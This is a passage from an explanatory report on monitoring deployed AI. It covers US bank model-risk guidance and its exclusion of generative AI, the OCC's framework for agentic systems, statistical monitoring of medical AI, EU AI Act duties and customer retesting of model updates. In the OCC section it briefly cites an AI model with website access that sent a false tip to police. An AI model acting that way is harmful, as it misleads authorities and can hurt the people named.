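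NIST did not record the workshops, so the quotations are near-verbatim notes. They are also anonymous, so a reader can't check whether a complaint about stale models came from a bank with a credit model or a company with a chatbot. That difference matters a lot for deciding whether older methods fail on newer systems.

NIST's questions also influenced the answers, because they were mostly about gaps, barriers and concerns and gave respondents little reason to mention techniques that work well. The consultation took place in spring 2025, before researchers published several of the methods described in earlier sections, such as OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations, so some of the gaps may have narrowed.

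### What bank regulators kept from 2011

Official guidance for banks is much older and more specific, but it now does not cover language models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

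The guidance keeps the three parts of validation (conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis) and the principle of effective challenge. Banks should still validate the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

The new guidance is looser in other respects. Under the 2011 guidance, regulators expected banks to review every model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve now says the frequency depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also allows reviewers to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others when examining its theory is not practical. This is sensible for neural networks, because their design reveals little about why they give a particular answer.

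None of this guidance is binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the Federal Reserve adds that regulators may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

### Two readings of the exclusion

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators don't say whether they think the old methods fail on such systems or just think it is too early to write rules.

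Model validation methods are arguably a poor fit for advanced AI systems. Like the 2011 text, the guidance covers only models that produce "quantitative estimates". When an AI system drafts a letter to a customer, there is often no later outcome to compare the letter with. A model's conceptual soundness is also difficult to review if its developer won't disclose the training data.

But the exclusion is broader than this argument justifies. Suppose a bank uses a language model to estimate the probability of default from each loan application. The output is a number, and the bank can back-test it against later defaults, as with any other credit model. The guidance still excludes this system because the exclusion is based on the type of technology rather than the type of output.

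The regulators' own explanation fits better with the view that fixed rules would be premature. They promised a request for information (a formal call for public comment) on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post from an industry group, calls the exclusion "not a retreat" but an opening for comments. In April the agencies said they would issue the request "in the near future". It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so there are no responses yet to show which methods banks find usable.

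On either reading, banks remain responsible for these systems. The guidance tells them to rely on their own risk management to choose suitable controls for anything it doesn't cover. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same point.

### What bank examiners are doing meanwhile

Supervisors have begun to act without waiting for the comments. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker,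 2026), an opinion piece from the same month, argues that examiners already have some usable tools. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want more than that, and want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusion of agentic AI.

On 4 November the OCC partly filled a gap in its April guidance, which leaves out generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework, mainly concerning these systems, for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", in line with an executive order. Like the April guidance, the framework is non-binding, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly.

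The framework rates a system's risk by what could go wrong and how much freedom the system has, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). The false tip to the Philadelphia police supports this approach, since it came from one of Anthropic's smaller models, which had access to a live website.

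Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to reflect the randomness of the outputs and the possibility that vendors update a model continuously. This is further evidence that the regulators still see some value in the older methods.

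Morrison Foerster also reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Sampling suits average performance but can easily miss rare events, just as it can miss rare failures in chatbot conversations. For rare events, a bank will benefit more from limiting what an agent can do, such as which payments it may start.

### Monitoring plans for medical AI

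In medicine, monitoring can lag far behind even for ordinary predictive models. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some companies may have had plans they didn't publish.

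In June 2025 Dolin and colleagues proposed that monitoring should consist of statistical tests with stated error rates. Once labels are available, a hospital can ask two different questions about a model's accuracy. Write $M_0$ for the accuracy at validation and $M_1$ for the accuracy now. One test looks for a fall of more than a tolerated amount $\tau$, and the other for accuracy below a required minimum $m$:

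$$M_0 - M_1 > \tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad M_1 < m.$$

A hospital needs both a minimum accuracy and a limit on how far accuracy can fall from a baseline. Suppose the minimum is 85%, the limit is three points, and the hospital resets the baseline every year. A model that starts at 90% and loses two points a year never exceeds the limit, but after three years it is at 84%, below the minimum. A fall from 97% to 88% stays above the minimum but is a strong sign that something has broken.

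They also suggest testing whether errors have shifted between groups of patients. If a model becomes five percentage points more accurate for adults and five points less accurate for children, and the hospital treats equal numbers of each, average accuracy stays the same. Comparing the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and correct answers before and after could reveal the change, although it requires more labels than comparing two averages.

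A weakness of these tests is that they assume the model is fine until the data show otherwise. With only 100 labelled cases, a test at the 5% level for accuracy below 85% would miss a model with a true accuracy of 80% more often than not. A hospital with few labels would therefore rarely get an alarm, and might mistake this for evidence that the model is working. Feng and colleagues' method for certifying a failure rate, described earlier, assumes the model is unacceptable until the data show otherwise, so having little data counts against the model. That is safer before release, but it would be useless as a daily alarm because it would go off whenever labels ran short.

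Dolin and colleagues consider the alternative of letting a model keep learning from new patients so that it adapts to drift. They object that this needs a steady supply of labels, and that a regulator can't trace an error if the model that made it no longer exists. The second objection also applies when a hospital rents a language model that the provider updates without notice.

Reports of harm are a poor substitute for such tests. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at every AI device that the FDA had cleared up to July 2023 and found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, or people may seldom recognise or report their errors. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of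 adverse events and found a lot of missing, vague or misleading information. The reports don't cover the most significant risks, such as training data that don't represent the patients. A model that misses slightly more tumours than it did last year also produces no single incident that a nurse could report, as a broken pump would.

### The European duty to monitor

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and must check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

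Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. Systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as are many medical devices. A language model that screens CVs therefore falls under the same duty as a model built only for that task, whereas the American approach excludes generative AI by type. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents.

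As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied its high-risk rules to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current text of the Act before relying on either set of dates.

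Article 72 doesn't specify how large a drop in performance the monitoring must be able to detect. A provider could have a monitoring plan and collect data for years, yet have too few labels to notice a ten-point drop. Requiring stated error rates, as Dolin and colleagues demand, would address this omission.

### Customers who retest updates

A hospital or bank that rents a language model can also protect itself by running its own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers treat a new version of a model as software firms treat a new version of a library, and adopt it only after it passes those tests.

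The customer first writes down what its application needs, such as valid JSON (a standard data format) in every reply meant for another program. It then groups its tests by the kind of damage a failure would do, such as a security hole or a billing error, and scores each group separately so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in another. If any group falls below its threshold, the customer holds back the update, changes its prompts or switches to a fallback.

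A customer's needs can differ sharply from what a benchmark measures. Chishti and colleagues cite the finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that fall came from the model adding formatting marks around the code. A person could easily delete these marks, but they would break a program that ran the code automatically.

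In a small trial of the proposal, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, ran each prompt three to five times, and checked much of the output by hand. Code for databases and logins was stable across models, but structured output varied a lot. Most of the comparisons were between models that Anthropic sells under different names, so they are better evidence about switching models than about silent updates. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced change. Chance could also explain it, because the same model's output for some prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

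Practitioners set their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to set them properly. Some of the arithmetic is simple, though. Five runs are too few, since a model that passes a test only 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the pass rate is above 95%, a customer needs 59 passes in a row. A 100% threshold, on the other hand, can be too strict. If 99% of a model's replies are correctly formatted and the customer checks 125 of them, the model will fail 72% of the time.

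Retesting before adoption also works only if the customer can refuse the update. The customer can do this if the provider offers dated versions and keeps the old one running long enough. If the provider replaces the model at the same address, the new version is already answering patients or borrowers when the tests begin. The customer then needs a way to notice the change, such as the checks with nearly tied prompts described earlier, and a second model or a manual process to use while it tests whether the update is safe.
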